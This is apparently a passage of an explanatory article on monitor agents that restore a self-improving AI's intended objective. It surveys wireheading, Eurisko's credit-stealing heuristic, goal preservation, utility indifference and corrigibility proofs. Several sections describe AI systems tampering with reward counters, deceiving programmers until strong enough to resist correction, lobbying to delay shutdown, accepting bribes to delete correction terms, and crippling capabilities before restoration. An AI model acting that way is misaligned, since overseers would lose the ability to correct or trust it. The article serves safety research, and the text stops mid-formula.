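# Monitor agents that guard and restore the objective of a self-improving AI

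## What is a monitor agent, and where does the idea come from?

A monitor agent is an AI system that watches another AI system to check whether it still pursues the goal its designers intended, and restores that goal if it has changed. The monitored AI is self-improving, which means it changes its own code, memory, tools or weights (the numbers that store what a trained model has learned), or builds its own successor. Because it can rewrite itself, its goal can change too. This may happen through a mistake, a shortcut to a high score, damage or outside tampering.

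"Monitor agent" is a descriptive name, not an established technical term. The relevant work appears under other headings: wireheading (raising a measure of success directly instead of achieving what the measure stands for), goal preservation, corrigibility (an AI's disposition to accept correction), value learning (having a system infer from evidence what people want), and model auditing (inspecting trained systems for hidden faults).

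### Objectives, utility functions and a program that looks for primes

An AI's objective is whatever its choices in fact aim at. Sometimes designers write it down as a formula, and sometimes it exists only as a tendency that the system acquired in training. The usual formula is a utility function, which economists use to describe preferences. It gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a machine that can play both chess and checkers. Before it acts it has to weigh one game against the other, and a single scale lets it do so. Where the result of an action is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

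EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Omohundro argues from a theorem in economics that an agent whose choices do not fit this pattern can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. Real programs only approximate the ideal that the theorem describes.

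Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, an undated talk on machine intelligence, offers a much smaller case. Take a program whose designers want it to find as many prime numbers as possible (a prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide). The program works through candidates and tests each of them. When a new number passes, the program writes it on a list and adds 1 to a counter. Its utility function reads the counter. The program can also rewrite its own code, for instance to install a faster test. Two quantities then matter:

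- U(intended) = how many different primes the program has found
- U(written) = the number in the counter

The counter matches the number of primes found as long as only the line of code that follows a successful test changes it. But after the program has found a thousand primes, one extra line could set the counter to a million without finding any more. Tyler asks how anyone can get a self-modifying agent to find primes "and not simply poke values into a counter".

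Raising the counter in this way is called wireheading. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), traces the word to experiments in the 1950s, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode in the reward area of a rat's brain. The rat could give itself a small shock there by pressing a lever. It pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost interest in food and water. Yampolskiy compares wireheading to counterfeiting. Money is supposed to measure useful goods and services, but a forger gets money without producing either.

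One point about the counter is easy to miss. If the utility function says "make the counter as large as possible", a program that pokes in a million has not changed its objective at all. It has found a better way to pursue the one it had. Omohundro makes this point about a chess machine with a register of games won: the weakness lies in a utility function that refers to the register, and it goes away if the function refers to games won in the world. A guard that looked only for *changes* in the objective would find nothing wrong with the prime-number program at the moment of the fraud. It needs something else to compare the program with, namely a record of the intended objective, what the designers meant the program to pursue. That record is the reference objective. (The designers' words may express their meaning badly, which is a difficulty of its own.)

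### The two failures of Eurisko

Examples of wireheading by machines were rare when Yampolskiy wrote, and both of his historical cases come from one program, Eurisko. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 to make discoveries in many fields, including mathematics, chip design and a war game with fleets of spaceships. It searched using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which lines of inquiry tend to be productive. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could examine, alter and create heuristics. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI, lists Eurisko among the first recursively self-improving systems.

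The program gave each concept a number called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell as the concept proved useful or useless. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how the Worth of one weapon in the war game fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour against it. Each concept also had a slot for the name of its creator, which was always Lenat at the start and later was more and more often a heuristic.

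Lenat used to leave Eurisko running overnight and, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, recalls often finding it "dead" in the morning. The program had changed its rules of judgement so that "making no errors at all" counted for as much as "making productive new discoveries". Doing nothing avoided all errors, so Eurisko did nothing until morning. Yampolskiy credits the quotation to Lenat's 1983 paper, but the passage does not appear there, so this account relies on Yampolskiy's report.

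Lenat's paper does contain the other episode. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, which it labelled H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not see why it was so good. When they watched it run, they found that it only added its own name to the discoverers of any new conjecture that received a high Worth. Johnson tells the story slightly differently, saying that the rule searched the pool of new concepts for the most valuable ones and put its name in their creator slots.

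Yampolskiy classifies both episodes as wireheading. In the "no errors" episode, the standard itself changed, and Eurisko actually met the new one. With H59, the standard stayed the same, but the rule falsified the record of which rules had met it. This second failure was harder to notice. Anyone could see that an idle program was in trouble, but H59 looked like the best rule in the system, and an observer who had only the scores would have rewarded it. Lenat caught it because he read the rule and traced what it did.

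Lenat's paper describes a third fault, which was resolved by luck. Eurisko produced a heuristic under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko eliminated. Nobody had to intervene, although the program had not been designed to be safe from such a rule.

### From a protected core to a second mind

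H59 was hard to guard against in general because, as Lenat saw, the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he wrote into it. He therefore added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. In the prime-number program, the same fix would store the counter and the line that increments it in memory that the program can read but not write.

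Yampolskiy expects that blocking a system's access to its own reward function will work for early systems and any system below human ability, but he thinks it would backfire for systems far above human ability. He argues that a system without this access may be less capable than one that has it. A very intelligent system could also break the protection or get a third party to break it. If it worked out that its designers had shut it out on purpose, it might try to influence them. Tyler calls walling off a utility function "destined to fail". Omohundro worries more generally that a capable system would treat any barrier against self-modification as another problem to solve. None of them offers experimental evidence, and they were reasoning about systems that did not exist when they wrote. Their arguments depend on the assumption that the system would gain from getting past the barrier.

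Even setting superintelligence aside, a wall cannot detect its own failure. Yampolskiy's survey of remedies includes one that could detect when something has gone wrong. Under external controls, he first describes how human societies deal with their own wireheads, through law, religious rules, surveillance, and counselling or rehabilitation to bring addicts back to a normal state. He doubts that outside rules would work well on intelligent machines, but a network of such machines might keep its members in order. If future machines consist of several connected minds, he writes, "an unaffected mind, not subject to the extra reward" could detect wireheading in the others and adjust it.

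That sentence covers most of what a monitor agent is, a separate watcher that both detects and corrects faults. Yampolskiy does not say how the detection or adjustment would work, and he reports no test. His argument depends on the word "unaffected". If a second program watches the prime-number program but its own utility function reads the same counter, a false million raises its score too, and it has no reason to interfere. If its utility function depends instead on how many errors it correctly reports to the designers, the false million does not raise its score. The watcher's independence therefore depends on its design, and using two programs does not guarantee it.

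The proposal predates this article. Yampolskiy cites Stuart Armstrong's 2007 essay *Chaining God* for the network that keeps its members in line, and Ben Goertzel's 2003 work on "mindplexes" for the machine made of several minds. He also cites Tyler, who names police surveillance as one of the main ways societies keep wireheading rare and expects such surveillance to increase greatly. It is an open question where the idea of one machine policing another's goals first appeared.

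*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and the systems that measure utility from corruption. In his talk on the paper, Omohundro adds that when an agent has many components, the whole often behaves irrationally because individually rational parts conflict. H59 fits that description well, since it scored highly by its own measure while Eurisko as a whole gained nothing from it. If a system's own parts can threaten its utility function, then protecting the function includes policing those parts.

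Internal policing of this kind differs from a monitor agent in whom it serves. It defends the utility function that the system has now. If Eurisko had possessed a perfectly loyal internal guard, and the guard had taken up its duties after the "no errors" rule came in, it would have defended the rule that kept the program idle. A monitor agent is supposed to hold the system to the designers' intended objective, including when the system's current objective is a different one. (Omohundro and others also argue that a rational agent would keep its goals stable by its own choice; if they are right, a monitor has less to do.)

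### The four parts of a monitor

Any monitor, human or machine, needs a reference objective and ways to observe the system, compare its observations with that objective, and intervene. Lenat had informal versions of all four with Eurisko. He reviewed its runs about every twelve hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and raised the value of those he understood and liked.

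| Part | Lenat's watch over Eurisko | A monitor for the prime-number program |
|---|---|---|
| Reference objective | His own idea of a worthwhile discovery | A protected record: one point for each different prime, with an exact test of primality |
| Observation | Reading the night's results and following single rules at work | Access to the counter, the list of primes, the code and a log of changes |
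| Comparison | His judgement of whether a heuristic was sound | Fresh tests on numbers from the list, and a check that the counter equals the length of the list |
| Intervention | Deleting heuristics, and moving some code out of the program's reach | Stopping the program, correcting the counter, or going back to an earlier saved version |

A rollback is a return to a saved version. It is one form of restoration, meaning any intervention that brings the AI back to the intended objective.

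Several proposed remedies have some parts of a monitor but lack others. Lenat's protected code guards a scoring rule but observes nothing. Yampolskiy discusses a scheme in which an agent may edit its reward function, but the function resets to its original form after a short time or a fixed number of steps. This scheme has a reference and an intervention but no observation or comparison, because the reset happens on schedule whether or not anything is wrong. He objects that the agent could make one temporary edit after another and end up in the same bad state. If the prime-number program put its extra line straight back after a daily reset at noon, the counter would be false again from one minute past noon.

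Yampolskiy also suggests behavioural profiling, in which an observer learns how an agent normally acts and looks for departures. This provides observation and comparison, but somebody still has to act on the alarm. The choice of reference also matters, because a profile records what the agent used to do. If the prime-number program had been tampering with its counter since the first day, the profile would include the tampering as normal behaviour.

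A monitor agent should be able to intervene without the cooperation of the system it is correcting. In Eurisko, interruptions did depend on the program's cooperation. When a user typed one, Eurisko put the request on its own agenda as a task with a very high but finite priority. Lenat writes that Eurisko kept the initiative at all times and handled interruptions quickly only because its rules of courtesy required it to. Those rules were concepts like any others in the program, and so were open to revision. This did no harm in a program that designed imaginary fleets, and Lenat could always edit it from outside. But a monitor that could only file requests with the AI it monitored would have no power over an AI that had rewritten its courtesy rules.

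### Drift, corruption and authorised revision

Not every change in an objective is a fault, and the faults do not all arrive in the same way.

Drift is an unauthorised change that builds up over many small modifications. Suppose the prime-number program begins with an exact test that tries every possible divisor. To save time, the program replaces it with a test that relies on a theorem of Fermat. If *p* is a prime other than 2, then dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by *p* leaves a remainder of 1, and the same holds with 3 in place of 2 if *p* is not 3. The program checks both remainders. Nearly all composite numbers fail, but 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) passes. Later the program drops the check with 3 for more speed, and now 341 (11 × 31) passes as well. Each change makes the program faster but also moves it a little further from counting primes towards counting numbers that resemble primes. A monitor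 that compared each version only with the one before would see a series of small gains in speed and could miss the drift.

Eurisko made similar swaps. It found that EQ, an equality test in its programming language, was faster than another test, EQUAL, and could often replace it, so it went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. EQ was sometimes wrong, and Lenat reports that most of these substitutions were bugs, though a few were real improvements. He also writes that the program's attempts to modify its own control code always produced bugs. Eurisko was trading correctness for speed without anyone telling it to. If a self-modifying program makes such a trade in the code that defines success, its objective changes too, though these examples don't show that Eurisko's objective drifted.

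Corruption is a single fault, shortcut or act of tampering that changes the objective or its measurement. Examples include the line that sets the counter to a million and two of Eurisko's rules, the "no errors" rule, which changed its standard, and H59, which spoiled its records. Corruption can also come from outside. Yampolskiy mentions an enemy who reprograms a military robot through a computer virus, or captures and rewires it. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious agent, gives it the goal of burning them. A system can also corrupt its own objective by mistake. Omohundro notes that a system that wrongly alters its internal description of its goals may later act in ways that defeat its current goals (2008 paper, passage reprinted in Polish translation in Omohundro, 2024).

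An authorised revision is a change made or approved by the people entitled to make it. The designers of the prime-number program may decide that they care only about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, and rewrite the utility function to match. In the code, this can look exactly like corruption. A line that tells the program to ignore every prime without a twin is a revision if the designers put it there, and corruption if the program adopted it unasked or an intruder inserted it. The monitor can't tell which it is by inspecting the line, so it needs a trustworthy record of who approved which change. The reference objective also has to change along with the program. Otherwise the monitor would compare a program that counts only twin primes with a reference objective that covers all primes, and undo the designers' decision.

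## Would a self-improving AI protect its own objective?

If a self-improving AI protected its own objective, a monitor would rarely need to restore it. Several researchers have argued that a rational AI would protect its objective, and one group has proved a version of this claim. Their proof shows how much such an AI must know about itself. But an AI whose objective has been corrupted has the same reason to protect the corrupted objective, which is a problem for the monitor.

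### The goal-preservation argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The AI predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and scores them with the utility function it has at the moment of choosing.
2. Rewriting that function is one of the possible actions, and the AI can predict what would follow from it.
3. An AI with a different utility function would act differently afterwards.
4. Those different actions would usually lead to outcomes that score lower by the present function.

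The AI will therefore usually leave its utility function alone, because a future self that shares its aims is useful for achieving them. This holds even if the AI does not value the function for its own sake.

Yampolskiy quotes an illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed and can see that the pill would make him more likely to kill. In another passage Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro's chess machine reasons the same way about its register of won games. It predicts that a variant of itself that incremented the register directly would win fewer games, so it rejects the change. This works only if the machine's internal model represents chess and winning correctly.

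The prime-number program shows what the argument depends on. Its original utility function read the counter. Suppose the program instead has a better function, which counts the different primes it has actually found, and can switch back to the original. If it keeps the better function, it will find 100 primes in the next hour. If it switches back, it will set the counter to a million and stop searching.

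| | Primes found | Counter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the function | 100 | 100 |
| Change the function | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The present function gives the scores in the first column, where the change loses by 0 to 100. The changed function would give the scores in the second column, where the change wins by 1,000,000 to 100. The program therefore stays honest only if it uses the present function to decide. It must also have started with the right function, because a program that still had the original one would protect it just as well.

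### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will use at the next step, then receives an observation from the environment. It can choose any utility function at any step. This overstates what a real system could do, but a proof that such an agent is safe also covers agents with fewer opportunities to change themselves.

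The agent tries to maximise a discounted sum:

V = E[*u*(step 1) + γ × *u*(step 2) + γ² × *u*(step 3) + …]

Here E is the expected value, *u* is a score between 0 and 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The formula leaves open whether the agent scores a future step with its present function or with the one it will have by then. It also leaves open whether the agent expects its future actions to follow its present policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the policy that the modification would give it. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these two points.

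A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time. One example is a chess program that is rewarded for making legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Making this change at every step is provably optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it gives the highest possible total utility whatever happens on the board. That total is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 10 when γ is 0.9.

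An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function but does not account for how modifying itself will change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its modified self would act. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will provably also choose optimal actions by the original function. At each step, the proof supposes that the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act suboptimally after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, the suboptimal action lowers the expected value of adopting the new policy.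 Keeping the old policy scores higher, so an optimal agent keeps it.

Applied to the prime-number program, the definitions give three different decisions:

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Predicted behaviour after the change | Score for keeping | Score for changing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Sets the counter | 100 | 1,000,000 | Changes |
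| Ignorant | The present one | Goes on searching | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | The present one | Sets the counter | 100 | 0 | Keeps |

*Universal agents and utility functions*, an earlier forum post by Heinisch, compared agents much like the hedonistic and ignorant ones. She tested them on Orseau and Ring's "Simpleton Gambit", a bargain in which an agent receives maximal utility in return for becoming a simpleton that takes the same action forever. Heinisch leaned towards the hedonistic design, though she expected it to accept the bargain in some circumstances, and she invited readers to find its flaws. One reader proposed an agent that foresees how its choices would change but judges them by its current utility function. This agent, which is in effect the realistic one, rejects the bargain.

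The theorem about realistic agents allows a program to modify itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster, as long as its behaviour stays as good by the original utility function. It does not cover every kind of cheating. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess program might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chessboard program that sends the rewards. They also concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since such agents are defined as maximising the original function with correct predictions. The result is useful mainly for its conditions, which are that the agent knows what its modifications will do, plans perfectly, and begins with a utility function that captures what its designers want.

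### An agent that is right 99% of the time

Yampolskiy disputes the assumption that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but in real life he would have to predict its effect on his body from its composition, and a perfect prediction is almost impossible. Yampolskiy therefore supposes an agent that judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which he considers superhuman. It would still misjudge one change in 100. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as it started running.

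If the prime-number program replaced its exact test with Fermat's because it mistakenly assumed the two were equivalent, it made this kind of error. It would have evaluated the change by its current function, as the goal-preservation argument requires, but reached the wrong conclusion.

If every change has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance that *n* changes are all good is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37% for 100 changes and less than 1% for 500. Most of the trillions of decisions in the objection have nothing to do with the utility function, and an agent that altered the relevant code once a day would take more than three months to make 100 changes. The objection implies a limit on how many changes an agent can safely make, but gives little indication of how soon the agent will fail.

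The 1% figure is also open to question. An agent that wrongly rejects a harmless change loses some efficiency but keeps its objective intact. If it rejects every change it is unsure about, the error rate among the changes it accepts could be far below 1%. Errors may also be concentrated in a few agents. If 99 out of 100 agents have no relevant blind spot and never err, while the last errs every time, the average error rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen agent has only a 1% chance of ever erring, however many changes it makes. An agent may also get better at judging changes. If its chance of error started at 1% and halved with each change, its chance of ever making a mistake would stay below 2%.

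Yampolskiy also assumes that the agent cannot recover from a mistake, which is more plausible. An agent that has damaged its memory or its planning still has its old objective, so it has a reason to repair the damage. But if it has damaged the objective, it judges the result by the damaged objective and sees nothing to repair, so someone or something else has to restore the original.

If 1% of changes are bad, and a monitor checks each change and catches 99% of the bad ones, then only 0.01% of all changes are both bad and undetected.

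| Number of changes | Chance of at least one bad change without a monitor | Chance of at least one uncaught bad change with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 63% |

The monitor allows about a hundred times as many changes for the same risk, but a system that never stops modifying itself will eventually get a bad change past any monitor with a fixed miss rate. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the AI's errors. If the monitor were a copy of the AI, it would probably share some of its blind spots. A monitor that missed half of the bad changes would leave a 39% chance of at least one going uncaught in the first 100 changes.

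False alarms matter as well. Out of 10,000 changes, about 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 good changes, it raises 99 false alarms, so half of its alarms are false.

### Why a corrupted AI would resist restoration

The goal-preservation argument implies that an AI will protect whatever utility function it has now. Suppose a bad change has made the prime-number program score itself by the counter, and the monitor proposes to restore the function that counts primes. Under the program's current function, restoration would result in a score of 100 instead of 1,000,000, so the program rejects it for the same reason it would have rejected the corruption under its original function.

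Everitt and colleagues name resistance to modification as the main risk with realistic agents. Hedonistic agents are no easier to restore, because once the chess program has given itself a function that always returns 1, its only remaining task is to stop anyone from changing the function back.

The problem remains even if the AI knows what its designers meant. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximises a function U and learns that its programmers intended it to maximise another function, U*. By default, the agent has an incentive to stop them from correcting it, because the correction would lead to a worse outcome as measured by U. It may do best by deceiving them. In a particularly bad case, it would pursue U* only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction, and then switch to U.

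An agent that cannot prevent a change to its objective may still prepare for it. In a game from the discussion under Heinisch's post, an agent chooses A or B twice. Its present function gives 10 points for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. Between the two moves, a program will alter its function so that AB is worth 10 and AA is worth −1. If the agent opens with A, its altered self will choose B, and AB is the worst result under the present function. A realistic agent therefore opens with B. Its altered self will choose B again, which scores 1 point under the present function. Similarly, a corrupted AI that expected to be restored on Friday could spend Thursday making sure its restored self could do little about the counter.

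An ignorant agent would not resist a change to its objective, because it does not foresee how a new objective would alter its later actions. That makes its objective easy to restore but also easy to change by accident. Designers would like an AI that guards against such accidents and still accepts correction.

### Making an AI indifferent to correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

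- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and builds only new agents that are also corrigible.

The same conditions would apply to a monitor that acts on the programmers' behalf. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception or resistance would secure those conditions. An agent that still gained from deceiving its programmers would search for methods the penalty did not cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A sensible engineer would redesign the toaster instead.

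Making the agent uncertain about its utility function does not solve the problem either. For example, an agent that must learn what gives people inner satisfaction might find that drugs work well. It would then resist anyone who tried to turn it off, however unhappy the programmers said they were with the result.

They look instead at Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, a method that is meant to remove the incentive to resist. Their example is a shutdown button, but the formula can also be written for restoration. The AI takes an action, observes whether a restoration signal has arrived, and then takes a second action. Let U(current) be its current utility function and U(intended) the function to be restored.

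Simply switching from one function to the other when the signal arrives would not work. If the AI expected a higher score from U(current), it would pay to prevent the signal. If it expected a higher score from U(intended), it would pay to bring the signal about, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. The formula therefore adds a correction, *f*:

- Without the signal: U = U(current)
- With the signal: U = U(intended) + *f*
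- *f* = E[U(current) | no signal] − E[U(intended) | signal]

Both expected values depend on the AI's first action. In the prime-number case, the program's expected score is 1,000,000 without the signal and 100 with it, so *f* is 999,900. Adding *f* when the signal arrives makes the expected total 1,000,000 in either case, so the program gains nothing by blocking or provoking the signal. Once the signal has arrived, no further action can change *f*, so the program does best by finding primes. Soares and colleagues prove both properties for their shutdown version.

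They also show two ways the formula fails. First, the AI has no reason to make its successors obedient. Suppose the prime-number program is about to build a successor. A successor that obeys the signal would need an extra routine, which would reduce the final counter reading to 999,999. A successor without the routine would reach 1,000,000 but would ignore the signal and never look for primes again. Because the correction compensates the program for the lost primes, the formula values the obedient successor at 999,999 and the disobedient one at 1,000,000. The program would therefore build the disobedient one, and its designers could no longer restore it.

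Soares and colleagues call the other failure managing the news. The formula makes an agent choose its first action as if the signal would never come. In their example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points because it reasons as if the button won't be pressed. It builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An AI with the restoration formula could likewise arrange to trigger its own restoration whenever things went badly.

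Soares and colleagues think that treating hypothetical events differently might solve the coin problem. They consider the successor problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Restoration is also difficult because the correction formula is part of the utility function, so a corruption that replaces the whole function removes the correction too.

### Holtman's replies

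Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, traces part of the successor problem to the model that Soares and colleagues used. Their agent's utility function sits outside the world where it acts, so nothing can damage the function and the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world, where the agent or outside events could rewrite it. This more realistic agent has a reason to protect its entire function, including the part that makes it obey the button, so goal preservation helps keep the AI correctable.

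He tested the design in a simulated car factory. The agent can build ten cars per time step and gets 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. If it does not interfere, people press a button after the sixth step, and from then on it loses 2 points for each petrol car. It can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay the press. Without a correction term, the agent lobbied whenever it had any power to do so, and with enough power it delayed the press past the end of the 25-step simulation. With the correction, which the agent calculates at the moment of the press, it never lobbied in this factory.

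The correction alone did not ensure that the agent could stop its successors, because the agent was indifferent between building a second assembly line that it could stop and one that it could not. Holtman added a large penalty for letting the value available after a button press fall too low, and the agent then built the line it could stop. The penalty would not cover a line that made only petrol engines, because the agent's function counted finished cars. For such cases, he instead expects that a capable agent will want to keep control of its sub-agents anyway.

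Holtman proves that the design works only for worlds that meet certain conditions, and two imaginary animals show why those conditions are needed. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its function, and no agent can remain corrigible after that. The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. In the simulation, the agent refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its function, it refused until the bribe exceeded 5,000 cars. Such a penalty might lead a real agent to spend heavily on defences against remote dangers such as meteorites. It would also give the agent a reason to stop a monitor from overwriting its function, even to repair it. An outside monitor would be most useful where the design fails, because it could replace the function the Weasel scrambled and would gain nothing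 from the Cat's cars.

The button can only switch the agent between two functions that its designers chose in advance. A monitor may need to install a corrected objective that nobody had written when the AI started. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, provides an input terminal for this purpose. The agent has a permanent "container" function, which refers to a replaceable "payload" function. Authorised people can upload a new payload at any time. When they do, the container function pays the agent a balancing term:

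balancing term = V(old payload) − V(new payload)

V is the total the agent could expect from then on by pursuing the payload in question. If the prime-number program had this design, a monitor could upload the function that counts primes, and the program would be compensated with 1,000,000 − 100 = 999,900 points, as under Soares and colleagues' formula. The agent would protect the container but would have much less reason to resist changes to the payload.

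Holtman proves that, under stated conditions, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. This indifference is useful when the monitor controls the signals, but it would also extend to an intruder who uploaded a payload, so the designers would have to secure the terminal by other means.

The agent is also not indifferent to everything surrounding an update. In a second simulated factory, people would disable the petrol machinery by force if they saw that an update had no effect. Agents with moderate lobbying power tried to delay the update, although weaker and stronger ones did not. They did this because the balancing term is calculated from an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update and the people attack the factory.

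The agent also plans as if its payload will never change, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". He compares it to an agency that keeps granting subsidies under an old policy until a new one takes effect. In one simulation, just before an update, the agent stopped production to build petrol-car machinery it never used. In another, it failed to maintain the electric-car machinery it would soon need, until Holtman added a penalty for such neglect. A corrupted prime-number program could similarly delete its test for primes, since it does not need one to set the counter. It would then be unable to do its work once the monitor had restored its objective.

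### Ranked values instead of a single score

Nayebi's workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (January 2026) argues that no single reward function can meet all the requirements of corrigibility in every setting. The proof considers settings in which the agent receives no reward after shutdown, receives a positive reward for some catastrophes, and can rewire itself to receive a very high reward forever. An agent that adds up its rewards as they arrive will choose to rewire itself, as the hedonistic agent did. A realistic agent might decline, but it would still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

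Nayebi's alternative has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects, including changes to the agent's own values
5. doing the task

He multiplies each by a weight, α₁ to α₅, and adds up the results. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for breaking a rule ranked above it. For example, acting without approval moves the first utility from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 2α₁. His conditions require this drop to be more than 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, where B is the largest possible task score. If α₃ = 6, α₄ = 5, α₅ = 1 and B = 1, the drop must be more than 19, so a first weight of 10 is enough because it gives a drop of 20.

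Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. If the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors. He also extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, where he requires every new agent to inherit the same five values.

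The result for many rounds applies only to an agent that heavily discounts future rewards. One of the theorem's safety margins is smaller than α₄, yet it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is itself larger than 4α₄. This requires γ to be below 1/9, so the agent must give a reward in the next round less than a ninth of the weight of a reward now. The theorem would therefore not cover a self-improving AI that makes long-term plans. Its limit on the chance of failure also loosens quickly as rounds are added. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of the agent's errors by more than a billion. Nayebi says that his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and he leaves open how a model would learn the five utilities.

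He also considers an attacker who overwrites the AI's values. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. However, an efficient check is possible for a limited number of steps. A monitor could in principle check an altered AI's next thousand steps for violations, but it would then have to repeat the check for later steps.

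## Do the objectives of real self-improving systems change?

The agents in these proofs have explicit utility functions. Most self-improving systems today run on language models, which have none, so only experiments can show whether their objectives change. Few experiments have been done so far, and several of their results have simpler explanations than a new objective.

### How far AI now improves AI

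In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. AI at least collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work has reached AL5.

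Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also saw weaknesses in earlier evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like those in the report. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

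Claude therefore helps build its successors under supervision, but that supervision is under strain. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human code review as the company's new bottleneck.

Research prototypes are much smaller, but some run the whole loop without human involvement. Many are inspired by Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical system, so the prototypes make a change and measure the result. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one agent that develops its own tools while working on a task. Two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can even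 edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### Telling a changed objective from other faults

A language model computes its next words from its weights and the text it has been given. The text may state a goal, but the model may not pursue it. Researchers have to infer the model's real goal from its behaviour, because they can't read it in the weights as they could read a line of code.

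The weights are also only one of the places where a change can happen. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide a self-improving agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out steps and combines their results). They write one round of self-improvement as:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

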